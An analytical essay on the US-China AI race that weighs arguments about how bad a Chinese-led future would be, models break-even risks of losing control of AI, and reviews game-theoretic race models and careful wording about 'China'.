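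In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes a similar case but says more about who else might abuse AI. He describes four tools for seizing or keeping power: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups that worry him, followed by democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own. He puts the party first because no other country combines advanced AI, autocratic government and high-tech surveillance to the same degree. This reason passes the equal-criteria test, since it would apply to any country with those three features.

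Amodei sees two ways for AI to make autocracy permanent. Each generation of AI could help build the next, so that the leading country kept pulling ahead. Or several powers could stay roughly equal and each use AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow. The second danger does not depend on any country dominating the world, so it remains even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about the first premise. But in that case, an American lead would not help people in China unless the United States used it against their government.

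Amodei does want democracies to use their lead in this way, at least to some extent. He writes that they could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and that their intelligence services should weaken autocracies from within. *China Derangement Syndrome* cites a passage from the same essay as a sign that part of the fear is about China becoming too strong to overthrow. Chinese leaders would have good reason to see a lead with that purpose as a threat, even if its supporters call it defensive.

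His company, Anthropic, is more cautious about whether anyone would win for good. It says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest instead. As an example of what even a temporary lead could do, it says that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. That would have been a serious danger to other countries, but temporarily more effective hacking is very different from permanent rule.

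In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. He still accepts the argument from values. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants democratic countries to stay ahead of China, and thinks the size of their lead limits how far they can slow down.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would matter so little. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make them irrelevant. This last question is a serious problem for the case that a Chinese lead would be dangerous,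 because more powerful AI would make a lead more decisive but would also be harder to control.

### What the party might do with dominance

Arjun Panickssery wrote *China Derangement Syndrome* mainly to dispute the fear that China would overthrow Western governments. He compares military budgets and bases, and argues that China has almost never backed coups abroad and has settled most of its border disputes in Central and Southeast Asia peacefully, often taking the smaller share of the land. He also quotes Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who thought Americans felt obliged to spread their values everywhere while China did not claim that its institutions were relevant to others.

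Panickssery's boldest claim is that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country that doesn't border it. LessWrong readers replied that the Chinese admiral Zheng He's fleet fought in Sri Lanka in the 15th century, and that a country could conquer much of the world by attacking one neighbour at a time. The People's Republic has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, though the last of those wars began in 1979.

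The bigger objection was that the post did not mention Taiwan or Hong Kong. Panickssery replied that the dispute over Taiwan does not threaten the West, and that he had meant ideological interference overseas, of the kind America, the Soviet Union and the European empires practised. Another reader disagreed because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Panickssery has a point on the narrow question of aims, since a government that wants Taiwan because it considers the island part of China does not necessarily want to rule places it does not claim.

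Hong Kong and Taiwan are better evidence about how the party would rule. Britain returned Hong Kong in 1997 after Beijing promised to let the city keep its own system for 50 years. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law, and within a few years the authorities had jailed many opposition politicians and forced the largest pro-democracy newspaper to close. This is the nearest thing to an experiment in how the party treats a relatively free society after gaining control of it. The party might govern distant countries more loosely, but Taiwan's roughly 23 million people have reason to expect the same treatment as Hong Kong.

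One reader of Panickssery's post thought China would obviously take over the world if it had a monopoly on superintelligence and could do so easily and with almost no downside. That is plausible of China, but also of many other governments. Past conduct is a poor guide to what any country would do with much greater power, so China's foreign policy is weak evidence for either side. The third premise must therefore rest mainly on how the party treats people already under its control, which is much worse than its recent conduct abroad.

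### How good life could be under the party

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate how good a future dominated by the party would be. The contributor, who is not American but has many American friends, wondered whether supporting the United States was just a bias. In the estimate, the contributor gives most weight to the welfare of everyone who might ever live, possibly trillions of people or digital minds, and little independent weight to democracy or rights.

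From this point of view, the contributor finds some common objections to the party less decisive than they seem. Rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them might allow more criticism, because they would have less to fear from it. Superintelligence might also help central planners avoid disasters like the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward. Average welfare could therefore be fairly high. But the contributor admits that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, which is a strong reason to doubt that secure rulers would allow more criticism.

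The contributor's argument about minorities is harder to accept. The contributor argues that the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would matter little to the total value of the far future, because the party might have assimilated them by then or because few of their descendants would settle in space. By this reasoning, even destroying a people would hardly change the estimated value of the long-term future. Anyone who thinks the loss of a people is bad in itself should place less value on a future in which that has happened.

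The contributor still preferred an American lead, mainly because of what they call moral innovation. Over recent centuries many societies have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and the contributor's impression is that most of these changes began in the West. A liberal society is also more likely to listen to people with strange moral ideas, some of which may turn out to be right. Even if life under the party were pleasant, humanity might miss a far better future that requires further moral progress.

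This is a reasonable argument for open debate, but the evidence about China is thin. In the fifth century BC the Chinese philosopher Mozi was already teaching impartial concern for everyone, an idea close to the utilitarianism that the contributor favours. The post also notes that China came last among 24 countries in charitable giving, with 0.03% of GDP against 1.44% in the United States. These figures match a 2016 comparison by the Charities Aid Foundation. The contributor rightly gives the ranking little weight. It also places Russia (0.34%) above France (0.11%), which suggests that charitable giving is a poor guide to which country would better protect humanity's future.

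One reply to the post described a survey on whether some people deserve unbearable pain forever. About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with about 10 to 14% of Americans. A superintelligent government that shared this view could cause more suffering than any dictator has. But the questions were very abstract, and only 1,084 of roughly 3,000 participants across all countries passed the checks for careless or dishonest answers. The difference between the two countries is too small and uncertain for deciding which should lead.

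### A party, a state and a people

Surveys and charity figures describe the Chinese people, but the third premise is about the party. The party has about 100 million members in a country of 1.4 billion, and a few dozen people at the top make its most important decisions. Amodei and Anthropic both say their quarrel is not with the Chinese people. Amodei adds that the people have no say in what their government does.

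Taiwan is also the best evidence that if a future under the party were bad, Chinese culture would not be the cause. The island shares much of its cultural heritage with the mainland and was under martial law until 1987, but it is now a liberal democracy. A "China-led" future could therefore turn out very differently depending on whether the party, a later Chinese government or a Chinese company led it.

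The party has changed greatly. When Mao died in 1976, private business hardly existed in China, but by the mid-1990s the party was courting foreign investors. Many people then expected political freedom to follow, but in 2018 the party abolished the limit on presidential terms. Anyone who projected the China of 1976 or 2005 far into the future would have been wrong within decades.

Supporters of the argument can reply that superintelligence would end such changes. But it might keep the same rulers in power without fixing their aims. A leader's successors could become kinder or crueller with no one able to remove them. To fix the aims as well, a ruler would have to build AI that enforced his wishes after his death. The second premise therefore assumes that superintelligence would fix rulers' aims as well as end coups and elections.

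A commenter on the forum post doubted that the Western model of government would survive AGI, wherever AGI began, because groups with enormous computing power might break away and live under their own rules. They slightly preferred a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, despite their family's history with it, but considered both futures extremely risky.

### A dictator in the United States

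If AI is powerful enough to make a Chinese dictatorship permanent, it could do the same for an American one. Arguments that a future led by China would be worse often consider America only as it is now, with elections, courts and a free press. Rendall and colleagues raise this objection to Aschenbrenner, and Amodei supports it by ranking democracies second among the actors he worries could use AI to seize power.

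Amodei argues that AI could make it easier for a president to seize power. Today, a president would need thousands of soldiers, officials and police officers to cooperate, and many would refuse. With an army of drones, a handful of people might be enough. Amodei also says that the US Constitution probably wouldn't stop the government from recording conversations in public places on a massive scale, and that AI could search the recordings to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He wants new laws against such abuses and warns that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

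The person who gained control might not be a politician. According to Kumari, Sam Altman considers the concentration of power in one person or company to be one of the two major risks of AI. An American company that built superintelligence might be able to ignore voters and the government. The alternative to rule by the Chinese Communist Party is therefore a range of possible American futures, some of them very bad.

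Americans can vote out a leader, sue the government and publish embarrassing documents, which makes it harder for anyone to seize power. In China the Communist Party has already removed most such obstacles. This makes a permanent dictatorship more likely to follow from a Chinese lead than from an American one, although nobody can say how much more likely.

### How much risk would be worth taking

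An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision to race depends on the third premise. In the example, an American-led future has a value of 1, a Chinese-led future has a value of *v*, and loss of control has a value of 0. The risk of loss of control is 10% without racing and *r* with it. If humans keep control, the chance that the United States leads is 70% without racing and 90% with it, and otherwise China leads.

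The expected value of each choice is the chance of keeping control multiplied by the average value of the future that follows:

- Without racing: 0.90 × (0.70 + 0.30*v*)
- With racing: (1 − *r*) × (0.90 + 0.10*v*)

Setting the two equal gives the break-even risk, the highest risk of loss of control at which racing is still no worse than not racing:

*r* = 1 − 0.90 × (0.70 + 0.30*v*) / (0.90 + 0.10*v*)

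| Value of a Chinese-led future (*v*) | Break-even risk with racing | Increase over 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (much worse than loss of control) | 55% | 45 points |
| 0 (as bad as loss of control) | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 9.5 points |
| 0.9 | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| 1 (as good as an American-led future) | 10% | None |

The result depends mainly on the third premise. An analyst who sets *v* at 0 can accept 11 times as much added risk as one who sets it at 0.9, even if they agree about everything else. If racing raised the risk to 15%, the first analyst would favor racing and the second would not.

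A value of 0 means that a future under the party is no better than one in which AI escapes human control and perhaps kills everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the example, a low enough risk of losing control would be worth taking at any *v* below 1. But officials who accept a 25% risk are implicitly setting *v* below about 0.25, and should have to defend that value.

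The contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum could reach a low *v* without expecting a Chinese-led future to be miserable. If the best possible future is thousands of times better than a merely pleasant one, almost all of any future's expected value comes from its chance of being the best one. But if that chance is 10% under an American lead and 5% under a Chinese one, *v* is about 0.5, because an American-led future would usually miss the best outcome too. To justify a value near 0, the contributor would need to show that the best future is many times less likely under Chinese leadership, and an impression about where past moral progress began doesn't show that.

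Doubts about the first two premises also raise *v*. If AI gives no one lasting dominance, or the leader's values don't last, it matters much less who leads at first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader gains lasting dominance and, if it does, a 50% chance that its values persist. Suppose a lasting Chinese-led future is worth 0 and every other future is equally good, whoever leads. The chance that both premises hold is 25%, so *v* is 0.75 and the break-even risk is 14.6%. Even someone with a very negative view of the party should accept a risk well below 30% if they seriously doubt the first two premises.

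Uncertainty about the regime can also raise the break-even risk, because *v* is an average over possible futures and a small chance of something horrifying can lower it a lot. If there were an 80% chance that the Chinese-led future was worth 0.75 and a 20% chance that it was worth −1, the average would be 0.4 and the break-even risk would rise to 21.5%. People who worry about permanent torture or mass killing can use this to argue for racing, but they have to check whether an American dictator would be capable of the same things.

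The risk of dictatorship in the United States matters most if racing increases it. Suppose *v* is 0.5, an American dictatorship would be as bad as a future led by China, and there is a 20% chance that American leadership ends in dictatorship. If that chance is the same with or without racing, the break-even risk falls only from 19.5% to 18.4%. But if the chance is 5% without racing and 20% with it, perhaps because the government puts all AI development under a few officials in the rush, the break-even risk falls to 12.9%.

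The break-even risk also depends on the assumption that racing raises the chance of an American lead from 70% to 90%. If racing raised it only to 75%, the break-even risk with *v* at 0.5 would be 12.6%. Racing might not raise it even that much, since China could respond by racing too.

Aschenbrenner would object to the assumption that gaining a lead means sacrificing safety. He thinks a two-year lead would give American developers time to slow down at the most dangerous moment, while a two-month lead would leave them no margin. If he is right, racing early could bring *r* below 10%, and the United States should race at any *v* up to 1. This requires the country to build a long lead and then give up part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do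 what people want. They also note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent the United States from getting there first. The example leaves out war, so any break-even figure based on it is too high if racing makes war more likely.

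## Modelling two rivals or many actors

The break-even calculation treats the risk of losing control as a fixed number that Washington can know before deciding whether to race. In practice, the risk depends on how carefully the winner works, which depends partly on who is close behind. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how rivals push each other into taking risks. Its answers depend on which players are included, and many arguments about China include only two without giving a reason.

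### How a close rival makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

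Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety level then follows in four steps.

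1. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
2. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Overtaking is better when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
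4. A leader more careful than Δ/*e* would therefore tempt the second team to overtake. The leader chooses the highest level that avoids this, which is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

The paper gives the same formula. With a gap of 0.2, it produces very different races depending on enmity:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Value to second team of overtaking | Value to second team of staying behind |
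|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match in every row, as they should if the leader has gone exactly as far as it can. The teams are equally skilled in all three races, which differ only in how the teams feel about each other.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model measures skill and caution on the same scale, and nobody knows how many points on it a six-month lead would equal. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laboratory in second place could also lose control of its AI.

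### Whose enmity counts

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention letting it differ between teams as a possible refinement. If it does differ, the *e* in the four steps is the second team's enmity towards the leader, and the leader's enmity towards the second team doesn't appear in the formula. If an American developer is ahead of a Chinese one, the American developer's safety therefore depends on how bad the Chinese developer thinks an American victory would be.

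An American report that calls China uniquely dangerous would therefore have no direct effect on the leader's safety in this model. But it could have an indirect effect if Chinese officials took it as a sign of how America would treat them after winning. If their enmity rose from 0.4 to 1, for example, the American leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 with a gap of 0.2. The report would have a direct effect if China took the lead, because an American developer would then be deciding whether to overtake.

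Scholars of international relations call a similar problem the security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, another sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both may end up less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. Rendall and colleagues think AI could make the dilemma severe because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Two governments could each believe they were ahead, or one could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. Even a mistaken fear that AI had made a first strike possible could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis.

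In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information usually makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own. If both capabilities are public, the average risk is 67%.

The teams in the model have no agreement to inspect and learn only how close the race is, so this result is not an argument against inspections. An inspection under an agreement would also tell each side whether the other was keeping its promise, and the paper warns that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. The result is more worrying for a government that publishes estimates of a narrowing gap without any agreement.

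### Adding a third team

If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three. The gap shrinks with more teams because *n* random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the gap is one of those pieces.

At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety equals the gap, so a third team raises the average risk of disaster from 67% to 75%. At lower enmity, dividing the average gap by *e* would overstate safety, because a leader with a very large gap can't be more than completely safe. The paper's formula for the average over all possible gaps takes care of this, and gives these risks:

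| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 46% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 26% | 39% |

In this model, an analyst who left out a third team when enmity was 0.4 would put the risk at 35% when it was really 46%. If she also persuaded everyone that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, enmity would rise to 1 and the risk to 75%. Reducing enmity among three teams from 1 to 0.4 would lower the risk more than merging two of the teams.

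Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than skipping precautions. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, if skill can change a team's score by six times as much as dropping every precaution, and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

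The third team might be another company in the same country. A leader has to be secure against every follower, so the follower with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity sets the limit on the leader's safety level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company leads a Chinese one by 0.2 and a second American company by 0.05. The Chinese company's enmity is 1, which would allow a safety level of 0.2. The second American company's enmity is only 0.4, but its smaller gap lowers the limit to 0.125.

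A model with one American and one Chinese player would predict that ending all hostility between the two countries makes the leader completely safe, but with the second American company in the model, the leader's safety would stay at 0.125. A rule that stopped American companies from undercutting each other on safety would raise it to 0.2, and the Chinese company would then be the obstacle. The leader could be completely safe only if both the hostility and the undercutting ended.

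The example resembles the present situation in one respect. Chinese models are mostly six to eight months behind the best American ones, while the top American companies are often closer to each other than that.

### Would two rivals choose to hold back?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that all the teams are already racing. In other models, two rivals can choose whether to race or hold back. The usual pessimistic view is that this choice is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A more hopeful possibility is a coordination game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

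*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows how the same two countries could be in either game. In the model, each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by giving less attention to the risks. One of them is certain to succeed, and the first to do so receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* to dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

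If its rival accelerates, a country always does better to accelerate too, because both will lose *c* either way. If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of coming first, but loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 2. A country that accelerates alone gains 1.5 and loses 2, so an agreement to hold back can last. Now suppose each country becomes convinced that life under the other's lead would be worth 0 instead of 4. The gain rises to 2.5, and both countries have a reason to break the agreement, even though the danger from the technology hasn't changed.

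A longer version of the model adds the money that countries earn from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. With *B* back at 4 and *c* reduced to 1, accelerating alone has a net gain of 0.5, so a one-off game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, however, restraint holds only if the normal pace earns at least 0.06 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace must earn at least 0.5 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, but easier for a country that earns a lot from its existing AI.

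The RAND model treats the two countries as identical, but Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy and the United States more about building the best models. If so, the model may underestimate how willing China would be to hold back.

### How much losing matters

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a different result about fear of a rival. In its model, two players each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. A player who builds it either wins, or loses control of it and dooms both players. If neither builds it, nothing changes.

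Building while the other player pauses is a good bet only if the chance of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

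The harm of losing to the rival does not affect this threshold, but in the RAND model it can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. The models differ because nobody wins in the post if both sides pause, whereas in the RAND model countries that hold back keep working at the normal pace, and each still has a 50% chance of coming second. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a better argument against slowing down together than against stopping together.

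The fear matters in another way, even in the post's model. The table below uses that model's payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for doom.

| What happens | Your payoff if the chance of doom is 5% | Your payoff if the chance of doom is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At 5%, building is better for you whether the rival builds or pauses. At 20%, you do better by doing what the rival does, so your choice depends on how much you trust it to pause. Pausing is the better choice if you are more than 44% confident that the rival will pause too. If losing to the rival were five times as bad, at −5, you would need to be more than 71% confident. An agreement would still be possible, but less doubt about the rival could end it.

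Each additional rival makes it harder to be confident that all of them will pause. Suppose an official should pause work on superintelligence only if she is at least 71% confident that every other country or company able to build it will pause too. If she has one rival and is 90% sure it will pause, she should pause. If she has four rivals, is 90% sure of each, and they act independently, the chance that all of them pause is only 66%. She should then build, assuming she considers each rival's victory equally bad and each builder equally likely to win.

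The post treats China, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as possible rivals, but its model has only two players at a time and assumes that the first superintelligence can stop all later ones. A reader suggested that a leader might see personal benefits in winning, such as a much longer life. That would raise *W* and make building superintelligence attractive even at a higher risk of doom.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also concludes that taking into account existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

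### The case against racing and the case for it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that if both are true, a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

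A rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack American data centres before the work was finished. The United States could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what was coming, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win. But if the rival doesn't understand what is coming, the United States has no reason to race it. A project that large would be very hard to hide. And if the rival thinks it can win, the race must be close, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. Good security would stop spies from stealing the work and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

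The same assumptions make loss of control worse and probably more likely. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be terrible. The AI would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage before others caught up, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it will still build. By the same reasoning, the government should wait if a verifiable agreement reduced the chance of China building to below 10%.

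This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that governments want security more than power. A government that mainly wants to survive gains little more from winning the race than from everyone holding back. A government that wants to dominate the world gains much more from winning, and might race even at a high risk of disaster. Evidence about both China's and America's aims therefore helps determine which model fits. American talk of lasting military superiority fits poorly with a model in which both sides only want to be safe.

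*Against racing to AGI* doesn't accept that the first developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think and that winning may be worth less. They argue that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could protect countries from a dominant rival at much lower risk, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. This seems too strong for companies. A company could keep most of the profit from being first while the rest of the world suffered most of the harm from a disaster, so racing might be in its interest even if it harmed both countries.

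Rendall and colleagues also think both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they rely less on an agreement between the two. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give the other methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote both *Against racing to AGI* and, with Rendall, this paper, so the second paper is not independent support for the first.

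The opposing case often assumes that a small lead could become permanent, because each generation of AI would help build the next. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect one country to dominate in this way also assume that the leader can keep its superintelligence under control. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version of this argument in which the race differs from nuclear war because a country under nuclear attack can fire back, while a country that loses the race can't quickly build its own superintelligence in retaliation.

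*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a 2024 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer niplav, defends racing with a simulation that repeats the calculation many times using uncertain inputs. Racing came out better on average, which surprised the writer. But the post finds that campaigning for an international project would be better than racing if the campaign had at least about a 20% chance of success.

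This result is less opposed to the trust dilemma than it seems. In a trust dilemma, the worst outcome is to hold back while the rival builds, so a country that expects its rival to build should race. The two sides disagree more about the chance of persuading China to hold back too, and about how bad a Chinese victory would be. An analyst who compares racing only with holding back unilaterally will probably favour racing, because she has left out the option that critics of racing recommend, which is for both countries to hold back.

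### When two players are enough

A two-player model is a fair simplification when no one else can win or spoil the race in the period under study, each government can make its companies follow its decisions, and the question doesn't depend on differences between those companies. A study of whether the United States and China might fight over Taiwan comes close to meeting these conditions. So does a study of the largest training runs over the next year or two, because the two countries have most of the chips and the best developers.

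Any model of how carefully people build AI should include companies. In the RAND model, governments choose the pace and companies obey, but no government chose the release dates of today's leading AI systems. Beijing would be foolish to trust a promise from Washington to slow down if Washington couldn't make American companies do so. A model for this question needs at least two American companies, because a single "American developer" has no domestic competitor.

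Adding companies to a model can also lower its estimate of the risk of great-power conflict. *AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a race between governments could make such conflict more likely than a race between private firms would. An analyst who treats competition between OpenAI and DeepSeek as a race between governments could overestimate the danger of war and underestimate the pressure on safety within each country.

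Russia has no developer close to the frontier, but it matters in any model that includes war. Katzke and Futerman expect both Russia and China to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, since both rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence might even frighten Russia more than a race between them, though in a two-player model it would end the danger.

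India matters for a similar reason. If China built more warheads because it feared American AI, India might respond by building more of its own, and Pakistan might then respond to India. Rendall and colleagues also warn that states losing ground might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A country could do this without a frontier model, as the Soviet Union did in part with its "dead hand" system.

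Europe and the Gulf states are more important as suppliers than as likely winners. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy to host very large data centres. A model can leave them out only if it treats the gap between America and China as fixed, because a decision about exports or about who may rent a data centre could widen or narrow that gap.

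The number of players may also grow. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no chance of reaching AGI soon, so adding 72 players to a model of the next two years would be a mistake. Over 20 years, the least careful developer could decide the outcome, even if it is outside the United States and China.

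An analyst can test whether an actor belongs in the analysis by running the model with and without it and seeing whether her advice changes. If adding Russia changes the estimated risk of war by one percentage point but leaves the advice the same, a sentence about Russia is enough. A two-player model is inadequate, however, if adding a second American company changes the advice from "make a deal with China" to "regulate American companies first".

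Some advice depends much less on which actors are modelled. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that, whatever course the AI race takes, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' military uses of AI. Those preparations would be useful against several countries, but they would do little to make a nervous leader in the race more careful with its own AI.

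## Writing and speaking about China

A writer can merge several actors into one without noticing, whereas anyone who builds a model has to list them. For example, "China wants to win" treats several ministries, many competing companies and 1.4 billion people as a single actor.

In an August 2023 newsletter item on the competition for AI chips, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access, including smuggling", buying chips just below the legal performance limit, and investing in the domestic chip industry. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who generally admired the newsletter, emailed the Center to object and later published his email. He asked who this "China" was, and whether one body had done all three things for a common purpose.

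Readers usually take a country's name followed by a verb to mean its government, and Sourbut thought the sentence was false when read that way. "People and organisations in China" would have been closer. He also disliked a sentence saying that the United States and China had been competing for these chips for years, because the buyers were mostly companies. Google cares more about Microsoft's chip supply than Alibaba's, because Google and Microsoft compete more directly for customers.

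Sourbut suggested that the wording might be fair if the writer expected the Chinese government to seize the companies' chips and models one day, so that whatever the companies bought was in effect the state's. That is a forecast, and a writer who relies on it should say so. Sourbut also feared that careless wording encourages an us-against-them mindset and makes readers overlook deals that would help both sides. He offered no measurement of that effect, but his complaint about accuracy doesn't depend on it.

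### Three sentences rewritten

The newsletter's sentence is easy to repair:

*Smugglers have brought restricted chips into China. Chinese companies have legally bought chips that Nvidia designed to stay just under the American limit. The Chinese government has invested in the country's own chip makers.*

This longer wording helps readers decide what to do. Customs officers and prosecutors can pursue smugglers. The companies in the second sentence broke no law, so American officials who objected to their purchases had to change the limit, as they did in October 2023. Neither prosecuting smugglers nor changing the limit stops a government from paying for its own factories.

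The same wording is still common. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, describes a congressional hearing at which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called "China's smuggling of advanced AI chips" a pervasive threat. The possessive blames the state without saying what any official did. A few months earlier, American prosecutors had charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. A more accurate sentence would be:

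*Smugglers, some of them based in the United States, are supplying advanced AI chips to buyers in China.*

If Moolenaar has evidence that a ministry ordered the chips, or that Chinese officials knew and did nothing, he should say that separately, because it would be a more serious charge than the one he made.

Claims about what a country thinks are harder to fix. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, writes that China "correctly understands" that it is behind in AI, and that the Communist Party "knows" its members would make sure nobody in China obeyed international AI rules. No reader can check what China understands. The worry underneath is reasonable, though, and a writer can state it as a claim about power:

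*The party could tell regulators not to enforce an AI agreement against Chinese companies, and other governments might not find out.*

An expert on Chinese law could test the first half of that sentence, and an expert on inspections the second.

### Choosing the subject of the sentence

The right subject depends on what the writer can show.

| What the writer can show | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
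| A national total, or where something is | China | "China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels." |
| A decision by the central leadership | The body that took it, or "Beijing" where space is short | "The State Council issued rules on exit bans." |
| An act by a company, laboratory or person | Its name | "Moonshot released Kimi K3." |
| A danger that comes from a position others could also hold | The type of actor | "A developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded." |

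A writer who doesn't know who did something can say so. "Unidentified buyers in China" is more honest than "China" and just as easy to read. A headline or a radio interview may not leave room to name three actors, but a different verb often helps. "Banned chips are reaching China" is as short as "China is smuggling banned chips" and doesn't accuse anyone without evidence.

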